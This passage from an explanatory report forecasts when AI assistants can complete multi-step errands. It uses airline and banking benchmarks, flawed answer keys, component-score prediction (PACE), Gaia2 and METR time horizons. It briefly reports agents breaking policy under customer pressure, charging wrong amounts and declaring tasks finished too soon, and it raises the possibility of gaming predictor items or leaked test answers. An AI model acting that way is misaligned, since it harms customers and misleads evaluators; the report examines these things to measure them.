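Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to check the full record of each airline attempt for four kinds of violation: charging or refunding the wrong amount, skipping the identity check, making a change without authorization, and letting the customer talk the agent out of following the policy. Recent models commit far fewer violations than older ones, but wrong amounts are still the most common kind for every model.

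*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives examples of agents' mistakes on the same airline tasks. One agent refunded $200 for a delay when the policy allowed $100. Another charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a $1,000 budget. All the examples come from a scaffold that turned out to contain some of the test's own tasks as demonstrations, so the agents made these mistakes despite an unfair advantage.

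#### All or nothing

A payment also needs to be atomic, meaning it takes effect completely or not at all. A single database can guarantee this by undoing every change in a group if one fails. The flight errand involves separate databases at the airline, the bank and the hotel, and none can undo changes in the others, so each step needs its own way to be reversed. The airline can place a hold on the traveller's card, issue the Saturday ticket and only then collect the money. If it cannot issue the ticket, it releases the hold. An assistant that loses its connection halfway has to check the airline's records and the card before it tries again.

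The order of the steps matters too. Some tickets can't be changed, so the traveller has to cancel and buy a new one. An assistant that cancels the Friday flight before booking a Saturday seat can leave the traveller with no flight.

τ-bench covers little of this. One airline task does require the agent to cancel a reservation and then make a new one. An agent that stopped in between would fail, but it would get the same zero as an agent that never started, although only the first has cost the customer a flight. Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail at random, with a probability of 20%, and most models did nearly as well as before. That is encouraging, but their measure compares how many tasks the agents completed with and without the failures. It does not show whether an agent that had to give up reversed the steps it had already taken. In one case from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*,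 an agent paid with the wrong credit card and found that it couldn't reverse the payment.

#### Errors in the test

Rabanser and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as incorrect answer keys and ambiguous instructions, and they used only the other 26. *SABER* describes several of these errors. Under the airline's policy, a passenger with a delayed flight can receive a compensation certificate only after changing or cancelling the booking. One answer key required a $150 certificate although the customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Other tasks were too vague about what the customer wanted, such as an instruction to pay with "the credit card" when the profile listed two and the program accepted only one.

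According to *SABER*, errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. After correcting the tasks, the researchers tested three models again:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first without any change to the model. Part of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions that made the tasks easier as well as fairer. Still, a forecaster who used the original scores would have underestimated all three models and ranked them wrongly.

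Other weaknesses in the test can raise scores. *Veritas* (2026) found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution never changes the database. In tasks like these, the right response is often to refuse the customer's request. The program cannot tell a correct attempt from one in which the agent did nothing, so an agent that crashed at the start could in principle pass nearly half of the airline test. (*Veritas* picked out these 24 tasks for a different reason from the audit's 24, although the two groups may overlap.)

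τ³-bench includes repairs to the airline, retail and telecom tasks, so an airline score on the repaired tasks is not comparable with one on the originals. On the 26 airline tasks without known errors, the highest accuracy in *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard from Princeton University, is 83.1%.

The newer banking tasks are much harder. Sierra reports that when the test came out, GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of them on the first try and 9.3% on all four attempts. ZenML's *LLMOps database* gives 37.4% on the first try for GPT-5.5 in May 2026, and LLM Reference lists 38.1% in October for Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha. The company reports that the same model scored 76.7% on the airline tasks. Both tests require an agent to change a customer's records correctly, but the banking agent must first find the rules and some of its tools in hundreds of documents.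 A flight assistant that handles the rules of many airlines and hotels may face work closer to the banking test than to the airline one.

### Late-2026 scores compared

The table gives the most recent useful score for each ability. Several come from the systems' developers, and the dates differ by up to six months.

| Component | Test | Latest score | Human baseline | Gap to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
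| Understanding: speech | τ-Voice | 67% (April 2026) | None; text agents reach about 85% | Simulated callers; the agent works for the company |
| Understanding: asking | OSWorld 2.0, six tasks | 52.0% partial score (June 2026) | None | Very few tasks, and the score covers more than asking |
| Retrieval: web | BrowseComp | 91.5% (September 2026) | About 29% within two hours | Fixed answers, unlike fares and free seats |
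| Retrieval: long text | MRCR, eight requests | 96.3% (September 2026) | None | One text, not months of changing records |
| Action: tools | τ²-bench telecom | 95.3% (June 2026) | None | The company supplies the tools |
| Action: screens | OSWorld 2.0, full completion | 32.0% (August 2026 release) | About 1.6 hours per task; no success rate | Copies of websites that do not block agents |
| Transactions: airline | τ-bench, 26 sound tasks | 83.1% (2026) | None | Payment methods already on file; one database |
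| Transactions: banking | τ³-bench banking | 38.1% (October 2026) | None | One simulated bank; no recovery from half-finished payments |

The missing human baselines are a serious weakness. People also misread fare rules and enter wrong dates, so an agent that scores 83% might be worse than an experienced clerk but better than a tired traveller. The component with the lowest score also isn't necessarily the least mature. Web search scores 91.5% and screen use 32.0% partly because the search test requires a short answer, while the screen-use test requires more than an hour of work.

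### Checking a test before using its score

A test is saturated when scores are so high that further progress hardly shows. It is contaminated when a system has had access to the tasks or answers, and faulty when its grader rejects correct work or accepts incorrect work. A forecaster can look for all three problems in this order:

1. Write down the release of the test, the set of tasks, the scoring rule and who ran it, and compare only scores that match. Then work out the margin of error. At 80% on 50 tasks, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so two systems can easily differ by five points through luck.

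2. Find out whether the reference solution passes and whether an agent that does nothing fails. *Veritas* ran these checks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work on the command line. The reference solution failed on 22 of 66 tasks, at least in the researchers' own set-up.

3. Read a sample of failed attempts, or find someone who has. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and concluded that 15.3% were not the agent's fault. In 10.7% the agent had done the task correctly, and in 4.7% the task was broken, for instance because it asked for the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery. Rates varied from 21.7% for two of the web tests to zero among the 24 failures from WorkArena, a test of office software. If the average rates applied to an agent that scored 20%, its corrected score would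 be about 30%. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers did not review successes.

4. For each doubtful failure, compare the answer key with the written policy and with the data the agent saw. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) uses both comparisons on τ-bench. If the key contradicts the policy or the data, the fault lies with the test. Read some successes as well, in case the agent passed by doing nothing or broke a rule on the way.

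5. Estimate how many of the remaining failures come from the test itself. Suppose 4 tasks in 100 are impossible. They account for 8% of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, but 40% of the failures of one that scores 90%. A high score can therefore stop rising while the agents continue to improve. Leading systems bunched within a point or two of one another, as on BrowseComp, are another warning sign.

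6. Look for leaks. *TAU-bench Airline*, another Princeton leaderboard, removed all results from one scaffold after finding test examples in its demonstration file. Agents with web access can also come across a test's answers during the attempt, so check whether the testers blocked or recorded such searches.

7. Compare the score with results on newly written tasks. Out of concern about contamination, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on software vulnerabilities from the previous three months in addition to an older set. Its score was 100% on the older set and 39.0% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 78.5% to 5.5%. The new tasks may also have been harder, so a drop like this is a reason to investigate and not proof of a leak.

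8. If a corrected version of the test exists, use its scores and discard the old ones, even if that leaves a shorter record of progress. If none exists, carry a range into the forecast instead of the published number.

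## Predicting the whole assistant's score from tests of its parts

Testing a whole agent can take days and cost thousands of dollars, while tests of single abilities are quick and cheap. If scores on the cheap tests predicted scores on the expensive ones, a forecaster could track progress toward an integrated assistant without running one. This might work because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as if a few underlying abilities produced most of the scores.

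### A few abilities behind many scores

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) examined 77 language models on eight standard benchmarks covering subjects such as general knowledge, maths and programming. They applied principal component analysis to a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. This method finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most from model to model, called the first principal component, then the combination that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%, whereas all eight would be needed to describe the models if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises reasoning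 in maths and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

A formula then turns a model's values on the three components, S₁, S₂ and S₃, into a predicted score on a harder test:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃.

Regression fits a and the three weights to the models that researchers have already tested. (The full formula has one more constant, which makes no difference in most of the fits.) The curve is a sigmoid, or S-shape, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. Raising x from 0 to 1 increases the predicted score from 50% to 73%, but raising x from 2 to 3 increases the score only from 88% to 95%. An assistant that is already fairly good may therefore need large gains on component tests to add the last few points that unattended use requires.

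The researchers tried the formula on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agent tasks. They fitted it to the weaker models and predicted the scores of the top tenth, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, although these models scored much higher than any used in the fit. HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, had a large weight for both collections. General knowledge also mattered for AgentBench, and maths word problems for AgentBoard. The weight on programming is plausible, since a tool call is a simple piece of code.

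This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a few 2023 models in simple scaffolds. Ruan and colleagues also published predictions in May 2024 for models that did not yet exist, and checked them that September against 20 new models. The predictions held up on tasks such as subtraction and unscrambling words, which are much shorter than an errand.

The 80% figure can also mislead because the models in the study ranged from very small to very large. Large models beat small ones at nearly everything, which makes a single general ability look dominant. When a forecaster compares the five best assistants, the range is much narrower, and particular strengths and weaknesses account for more of the differences.

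### PACE: 100 short questions instead of an agent test

Song and colleagues applied a similar idea to newer models and harder agent tests. Their method, PACE, predicts a model's score on an agent benchmark from its answers to about 100 short test items. It works in five steps:

1. Collect the scores of 14 models on the agent benchmark and on about 44,000 items from 19 component benchmarks.
2. Rate each item's relevance, which is how closely the order of the models on that item matches their order on the agent benchmark.
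3. Rate each item's leverage, which is how much it contributes to the main patterns in the whole table of scores.
4. Choose 100 items, some for relevance alone and some for relevance multiplied by leverage.
5. Fit a linear regression to each group of items and take a weighted average of the two predictions.

A separate regression uses the differences between two models' item scores to predict which of them will do better as an agent.

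To test the method, the researchers removed one of the 14 models, chose the items and fitted the regression using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for every model and for four agent benchmarks.

| Agent benchmark | The agent's job | Mean error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer questions using the web and other tools | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83.3% |
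| SWE-bench Verified | Fix bugs in real software | 2.09 | 0.67 | 78.5% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fix bugs reported with images | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85.4% |
| SWT-bench | Write tests that expose bugs | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90.1% |
| Average | | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order of the models is exactly right, and 0 means it is unrelated to the true order. Guessing would put 50% of pairs of models in the right order.

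PACE's mean error of 3.80 points is roughly half that of an uninformed guess. One alternative in the study had a rank correlation of zero, so its predictions were no help in ranking the models, yet its mean error was only 7.49 points because the models' scores were close together. The estimates are also rough because the study had only 14 models. With so few, a measured rank correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

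With so many items and so few models, it is essential to test a formula on a model left out of the fitting. Lasso, a standard form of regression that chooses items and weights together, fitted the 14 known scores with a mean error of 0.51 points, but its error was 5.69 points when it predicted a model it had not seen. PACE's error rose from 2.88 to 3.80. A forecaster should therefore ignore any claim about how well a formula fits the models used to build it.

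The scores that PACE predicts are uncertain too, because GAIA has only 165 questions and SWE-bench Multimodal only 102 tasks. The researchers allowed for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of the agent tasks and fitting the regression to all the resulting averages. Without this step, the mean error was 4.57 points. The number of items mattered less, with an error of 4.02 points for 25 items and 3.30 for 400.

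Song and colleagues put the cost at well under 1% of what a full agent evaluation costs. At their prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595.

### What the chosen items do and do not reveal

The 100 items differ from one agent benchmark to another. For GAIA, 37 come from PlanBench, a test of planning, and 26 from IFEval, the test of following checkable instructions. Of the 100 items, 51 involve checking an answer, 11 involve calling tools and only 6 involve retrieval, although searching the web is a large part of GAIA. One item can count toward several abilities. For SWT-bench, 56 items come from PlanBench and 34 from a test of reading web pages as images.

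These counts show which items help predict an agent's score, not which abilities the agent needs. For SWE-bench Verified, 63 of the 100 items come from two tests of visual reasoning, although the benchmark asks the agent to fix software from a written description, with no images. The researchers explain that these items separate the leading models most sharply, while coding items hardly distinguish them because most of the models can already do the basic coding. The relevance rating also ignores whether a correlation is positive or negative, so PACE can choose an item that better agents tend to get wrong.

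PACE therefore selects test items that distinguish current models, and these may not test what the job requires. If every model could fill in a payment form, items about payment forms would predict nothing and PACE would leave them out, yet the flight errand would still fail without a payment. A worse problem is that PACE cannot measure an ability that none of its 19 component benchmarks tests. Its list of 11 abilities does not include paying, waiting for a reply or knowing when to ask the user.

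### How far the result carries over to assistants

Three of the four agent benchmarks are about software. The fourth, GAIA, is the closest to an assistant's work and has the largest mean error. Even GAIA requires only a short answer, so the agent never has to change a booking or spend money.

The 14 models, which include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, are also contemporaries. When the researchers removed one model, the remaining 13 included at least one from the same company in 11 of the 14 cases. Predicting Claude Opus 4.6 using Opus 4.5 is much easier than predicting a model from two years later. Song and colleagues warn that the error may grow for models unlike those in the set, and they advise updating the set from time to time. A stricter test for forecasting would fit the formula only to models released before a certain date and predict the later ones.

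A developer who knows the 100 items could also train a model to answer them without improving it as an agent. Even when the improvements are honest, the formula's prediction can be wrong, because it adds up item scores and so lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. This causes little error across existing models, since a company that trains a better model usually improves most abilities at once. But an assistant that compares fares well still fails the errand if the payment fails. Tests of whole assistants are needed to find out how often a single weak ability decides the result.

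### Gaia2: a test with a running clock

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Meta built around a simulated smartphone. The phone's 12 apps, including email, calendar, shopping and cabs, give the agent 101 tools. Each simulated user has hundreds of thousands of words of consistent messages, contacts and other records. The clock keeps running while the model generates its response, and new events can arrive at any time. In one scenario, the user is meeting a friend to view a property, and the agent has to update the calendar if the friend replies with a different time. The agent would face the same problem in the flight errand if the hotel replied an hour later that it had no room on Saturday.

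The scoring is stricter than in τ-bench. The agent may read freely, but every action that changes something must match a list that human annotators prepared, in a permissible order and at the right time. The automatic scores matched human judgments on 98% of 450 runs.

The benchmark has 1,120 scenarios of seven kinds. The results below are for three models from 2025, since *ARE* (2025) had already introduced the benchmark that September.

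| Kind of scenario | GPT-5 (high effort) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: find facts across apps | 79.6% | 57.7% | 57.5% |
| Execution: make a series of changes | 69.2% | 39.2% | 8.8% |
| Ambiguity: ask about unclear requests | 51.9% | 18.1% | 9.4% |
| Adaptability: respond to new events | 40.4% | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Noise: cope with failing tools and distractions | 35.4% | 20.4% | 15.6% |
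| Other agents: work through agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 20.4% | 14.4% |
| Time: act by a deadline | 0.0% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Average | 42.1% | 25.8% | 15.7% |

GPT-5 has the best average of the models tested, and weak models do badly on nearly everything, so a general ability is visible here too. But it leaves many of the differences between models unexplained. Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score about the same on search, yet Gemini completes more than four times as many execution scenarios. A forecaster using only their search scores would have expected them to be equally good assistants.

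The time scenarios are even harder to explain by a single ability. In one of them, the agent messages several colleagues and has to order a cab if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 completed 5.2% of these scenarios at its lowest effort setting, 2.3% at a higher one and none at the highest, because thinking for longer made it miss the deadlines. Going from the lowest setting to the highest more than doubled its execution score, from 31.9% to 69.2%, so regression on the other scores would have predicted a rise in the time score instead of a fall. When the researchers stopped the clock during the model's thinking, its score on the time scenarios rose from zero to 34.4%.

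According to Froger and colleagues, an average human annotator can solve every Gaia2 task, though more slowly than the models. Gaia2 is therefore a fair test of ordinary errands, unlike tests that most people would fail.

### The scaffold can matter more than the model

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) report the latest Gaia2 results in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*. They ran three models in several scaffolds on 128 scenarios of four kinds. Their best system, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in their own scaffold, completed 55.5% of the scenarios. It scored 87.5% on search, 59.4% on execution, 46.9% on adaptability and 28.1% on time. GPT-5 averaged 47.3% on the same four kinds in 2025, though over more scenarios. None of the three models is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the best assistants may do considerably better.

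DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored from 18.8% to 55.5% on Gaia2 depending on the scaffold, a gap of nearly 37 points and almost ten times PACE's mean error. PACE avoids this variation because all 14 of its models ran in the same scaffold, OpenHands. Its predictions therefore apply to a model in OpenHands, but users buy products whose developers chose a different scaffold.

Two scaffolds can also score similarly on GAIA but very differently on Gaia2, so even a perfect prediction of their GAIA scores would miss the difference. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a simple loop of the kind described at the start scored 72.7% on GAIA and 44.5% on Gaia2. AutoAgents, a scaffold that fixes the division of labour among several agents before the work begins, scored 67.9% on GAIA. On Gaia2 it scored 26 points lower than the simple loop and completed none of the scenarios in which circumstances changed.

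### More apps, lower scores

Newer tests suggest that scores fall as tasks involve more services. *MyPCBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a simulated user's personal computer. Anthropic's Opus model did everything right on 66% of the tasks that involved one app, but on only 36% of those that involved seven or more. The smaller Sonnet fell from 46% to 14%. Tasks with more apps also tend to be longer, and the test stopped every agent after 100 steps. Opus's score was still rising at that point, so the limit may explain some of its failures. OpenAI's models accounted for 235 of the 354 cases in which an agent declared a task finished too soon, a weakness that a test of clicking or searching would not detect.

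*MCP-Persona* (2026), which simulates personal applications such as email and social media, shows a similar pattern. Most agents did best on email tasks and worst on tasks that combined arbitrary apps, and no agent scored above 50% overall. The flight errand needs at least an inbox, an airline's site and a way to reach the hotel, so it is closer in difficulty to the combined tasks.

The clearest comparison of parts with the whole comes from programming. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), agents had to build web applications, each made up of several tasks. Five models averaged 87.69% on the separate tasks, but only 51.52% of the applications were acceptable as a whole. Both scores come from the same runs, so differences in models or scaffolds cannot explain the 36-point gap.

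### Equal averages, unequal reliability

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks every time. In *JoyFrontBench*, each model attempted every application three times. Qwen3.8 Max succeeded in 57.6% of attempts and Kimi K3 in 56.7%, so a formula that predicted average scores perfectly would give them nearly the same score. But Qwen succeeded all three times on 38.6% of the applications and Kimi on only 20.0%. A user who gives an assistant the same kind of errand every month would notice that difference.

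Tests of business software show the same loss. In *E-Bench* (2026), where agents change the state of real products, Kimi K3 averaged 73.8% but completed only 58.8% of the tasks in all three attempts. *BizAgentBench* (2026) counts a run as a success only if the agent reaches the goal and meets requirements on how it does so. Claude Opus 5 scores highest, at 64.0%. GPT-6 Sol scores 61.3%, but 40.0% when it has to succeed three times.

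The loss can be smaller. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) has 555 tasks in customer-management software, and its leader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 85.5% and completed 78.2% of them in all three rounds. Gemini came first overall in every round, but in one detailed breakdown it led in only one field, retail. Inkling Small did best on the travel tasks, with 78 of 93. With so few tasks per field and 16 models, a different model could easily lead a field by luck, so this is weaker evidence against a single general ability than the Gaia2 results.

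### When to predict and when to test

Prediction from parts suits a developer who wants to check a model every day during training, or to choose which of ten candidates to test in full. It can also help a forecaster estimate how older models would have done on a test that did not exist at the time. In these cases, the model resembles those used to fit the formula, the scaffold stays the same, and an error of a few points matters little.

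The same error is much more serious when the predicted success rate is close to the rate a user needs. Suppose a formula with GAIA's mean error of about six points predicts that an assistant will complete 92% of flight errands. The true figure could easily be 86% or 98%. Under the earlier illustrative costs, unattended use is worthwhile above 95.2%, so the prediction doesn't show whether the assistant is worth using that way. A forecaster should also test the whole assistant when its scaffold is new, when the errand involves waiting or paying, or when the question is about succeeding every time.

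Predicting a score instead of running the full benchmark saves money, but this matters less to forecasters than to developers. At the prices Song and colleagues give, running all 165 GAIA questions once with Claude Sonnet 4.5 costs about $63, which is affordable for someone who updates a forecast twice a year. Gaia2 also has a short version with 160 scenarios. Near a score of 50%, the short version has a standard error of about four points, which makes it about as precise as PACE. It also needs no assumption about how the parts combine.

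The two approaches work best together. A forecaster can run the whole-assistant test on about a dozen varied models in one scaffold and fit a formula that predicts the results from component scores. In an experiment on maths problems, Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models preserved most of the accuracy they got from 47. The forecaster should leave the newest models out of the fit, predict their scores, and then test them. The prediction errors give a realistic margin of error for the next generation, and a sudden increase in them is a sign that the formula has stopped working.

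## How errors add up over a multi-step errand

An assistant that does every step of the flight errand correctly 99% of the time still gets about one errand in ten wrong. If the steps succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance that all n of them succeed is the product of their separate chances:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each step of a ten-step errand succeeds 99% of the time, the whole errand succeeds 90.4% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 59.9%. For the errand to reach the 95.2% at which unattended use broke even in the earlier example, ten equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. A single weak step can also limit the success rate of the whole errand. If payment succeeds 90% of the time and the other nine steps 99.9%, the errand succeeds 89.2% of the time, and making those nine steps perfect would add less than one percentage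 point.

The rule needs success rates for single steps, which component benchmarks do not supply. The latest tests of web search, tool calling and airline transactions overlap, so multiplying their scores (91.5%, 95.3% and 83.1%) to get 72.5% counts many of the same failures twice.

Real steps are also unlikely to be independent. An unusual fare, for example, could cause errors when the assistant reads the rules, compares prices and pays. With ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the assistant would complete 95% of its errands if the steps all failed on the same errands, but only 50% if no two steps failed on the same errand. The 59.9% for independent steps lies between these extremes, and a forecaster who knows only the ten separate rates cannot narrow the range.

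Assistants can also recover from mistakes. If an assistant notices and repairs half of its mistakes before they do damage, a step's success rate rises from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance that ten steps all succeed is 77.6%. Most of this benefit comes before payment, because an assistant can easily repeat a bad search but cannot undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket.

### How many steps an assistant can complete

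The same rule shows how long an errand can be. Suppose every step succeeds with probability p, and let H be the number of steps that the assistant can complete with an overall success rate of s. Then p^H = s, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 95.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
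| 95% | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 69 | 4.9 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 9.8 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 49 |

When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost equal to −(1 − p), so H, the number of steps the assistant can complete with probability s, is roughly −ln(s) divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles H. With s at 50%, raising p from 99% to 99.5% increases H from 69 steps to 138, while raising it from 90% to 90.5% increases H only from 6.6 to 6.9.

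*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A rise in score from 99% to 99.5% looks like a plateau, but it may mean the model can do jobs twice as long. When a component's score levels off near 100%, a forecaster should look at the remaining error rate. If it is still halving, the assistant may be improving as fast as ever.

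### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula holds only if the success rate is the same at every step and the assistant never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first condition. Their motivating example was an agent choosing a flight, which has to look up the times, baggage allowance and discounts for each option and combine them. Their task keeps only the looking up and combining. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The researchers supply the facts and the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

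Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, answered without reasoning first, its chance of having a correct total fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the growing number of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Language models learn to continue text in the way it has been going, which may be why earlier mistakes lead to more.

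Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns helped, but in the flight errand that might also remove the $200 limit. Using models trained to reason at length before they answer worked best. Versions of Qwen3 with this training were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones.

Reasoning also lengthened the task that a model could do in one go. When the researchers gave all the words at once and required a correct total at least 80% of the time, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. By the formula, that is about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step. An ordinary test with a few hundred single-step questions could not distinguish two models that close in accuracy, although one can do a task five times as long.

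These are 2025 models and the task is artificial. An airline's website offers many possible actions at every step, and the right one may depend on what the last page showed. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real jobs. They also found that errors made later errors more likely in three more realistic tests, including GAIA. The product rule can therefore overestimate how often an assistant will succeed if its model does not reason first.

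Other evidence also suggests that agents have become better at recovering from errors. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read a sample of failed attempts by two OpenAI models. In 12 of 31 failures, a 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work, compared with 2 of 32 for the later model o1. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1 was failing at harder tasks, so these counts show how each model fails rather than how often.

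### Measuring length in human time

The number of steps in an errand depends on how it is described. The flight errand has ten steps in one description and perhaps forty clicks in another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the agent may finish them much sooner.

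Kwa and colleagues calculated the first horizons from 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people from one second to 30 hours. They collected more than 800 timed attempts by skilled people and ran each agent about eight times per task. They then fitted a curve to each agent's results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter, and the researchers had too few tasks to measure 95% horizons with any confidence.

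The figures have since grown enormously and become less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks, that the human times for many of them are guesses, and that the best models now complete nearly all the tasks. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the update's main result that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but that no model met the standard on work that requires judgment.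 This second-hand account gives no margin of error.

A horizon also depends on the set of tasks used to measure it. METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January and found that most new estimates fell within the old margins of error, which were wide. Zhao (2026) calculates in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about two hours on the old set and four hours on the new one.

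Doubling the time a task takes a human doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 of METR's tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

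For a forecaster of assistants, the biggest limitation is that the tasks are software tasks that a program can score automatically. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those where circumstances change during the work. They also found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems, so the human time for a task depends heavily on who does it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI in their own work. It argues that horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's, and that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

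### A half-life for AI agents

Most published horizons are for a 50% success rate, which is far too low for errands. To estimate a horizon for a higher rate, a forecaster needs to know how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility. He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute given no failure so far. (The minutes are those a person would need, not the agent's running time.) If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate on a task of length t is

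S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This is the rule for radioactive decay, so T₅₀ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work, which explains why it cannot simply do a one-day job twice. The rule is the product rule again, with minutes instead of steps, and it gives the same answer however finely one divides the task.

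Solving for other success rates gives

T_s = T₅₀ × ln(s) / ln(0.5).

The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about 1/69. The 80% prediction roughly matches METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That ratio is about a quarter rather than a third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

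The constant-hazard model fitted the human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have completed about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted that the human results combine people of different skill, which could produce the same pattern even if each person's hazard were constant.

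### Whether the hazard changes during a task

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis of METR's data, which used a slightly more flexible curve called the Weibull:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^q).

The hazard stays constant if q is 1, falls as the task goes on if q is below 1, and rises if q is above 1. The estimated q was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent that gets through the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute.

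For the same 50% horizon, a falling hazard makes short errands less likely to succeed, because more of the failures come near the start. Suppose the flight errand takes a person 20 minutes. The table shows the 50% horizon an agent would need to complete it at various success rates.

| Success rate on a 20-minute task | Constant hazard | Falling hazard (q = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 hours | 2.2 hours |
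| 95.2% | 4.7 hours | 27 hours |
| 99% | 23 hours | 387 hours |

The two curves give horizons that differ by a factor of two at 80% and 17 at 99%. METR uses a third curve, which Ord reports fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The 99% figure therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, and Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

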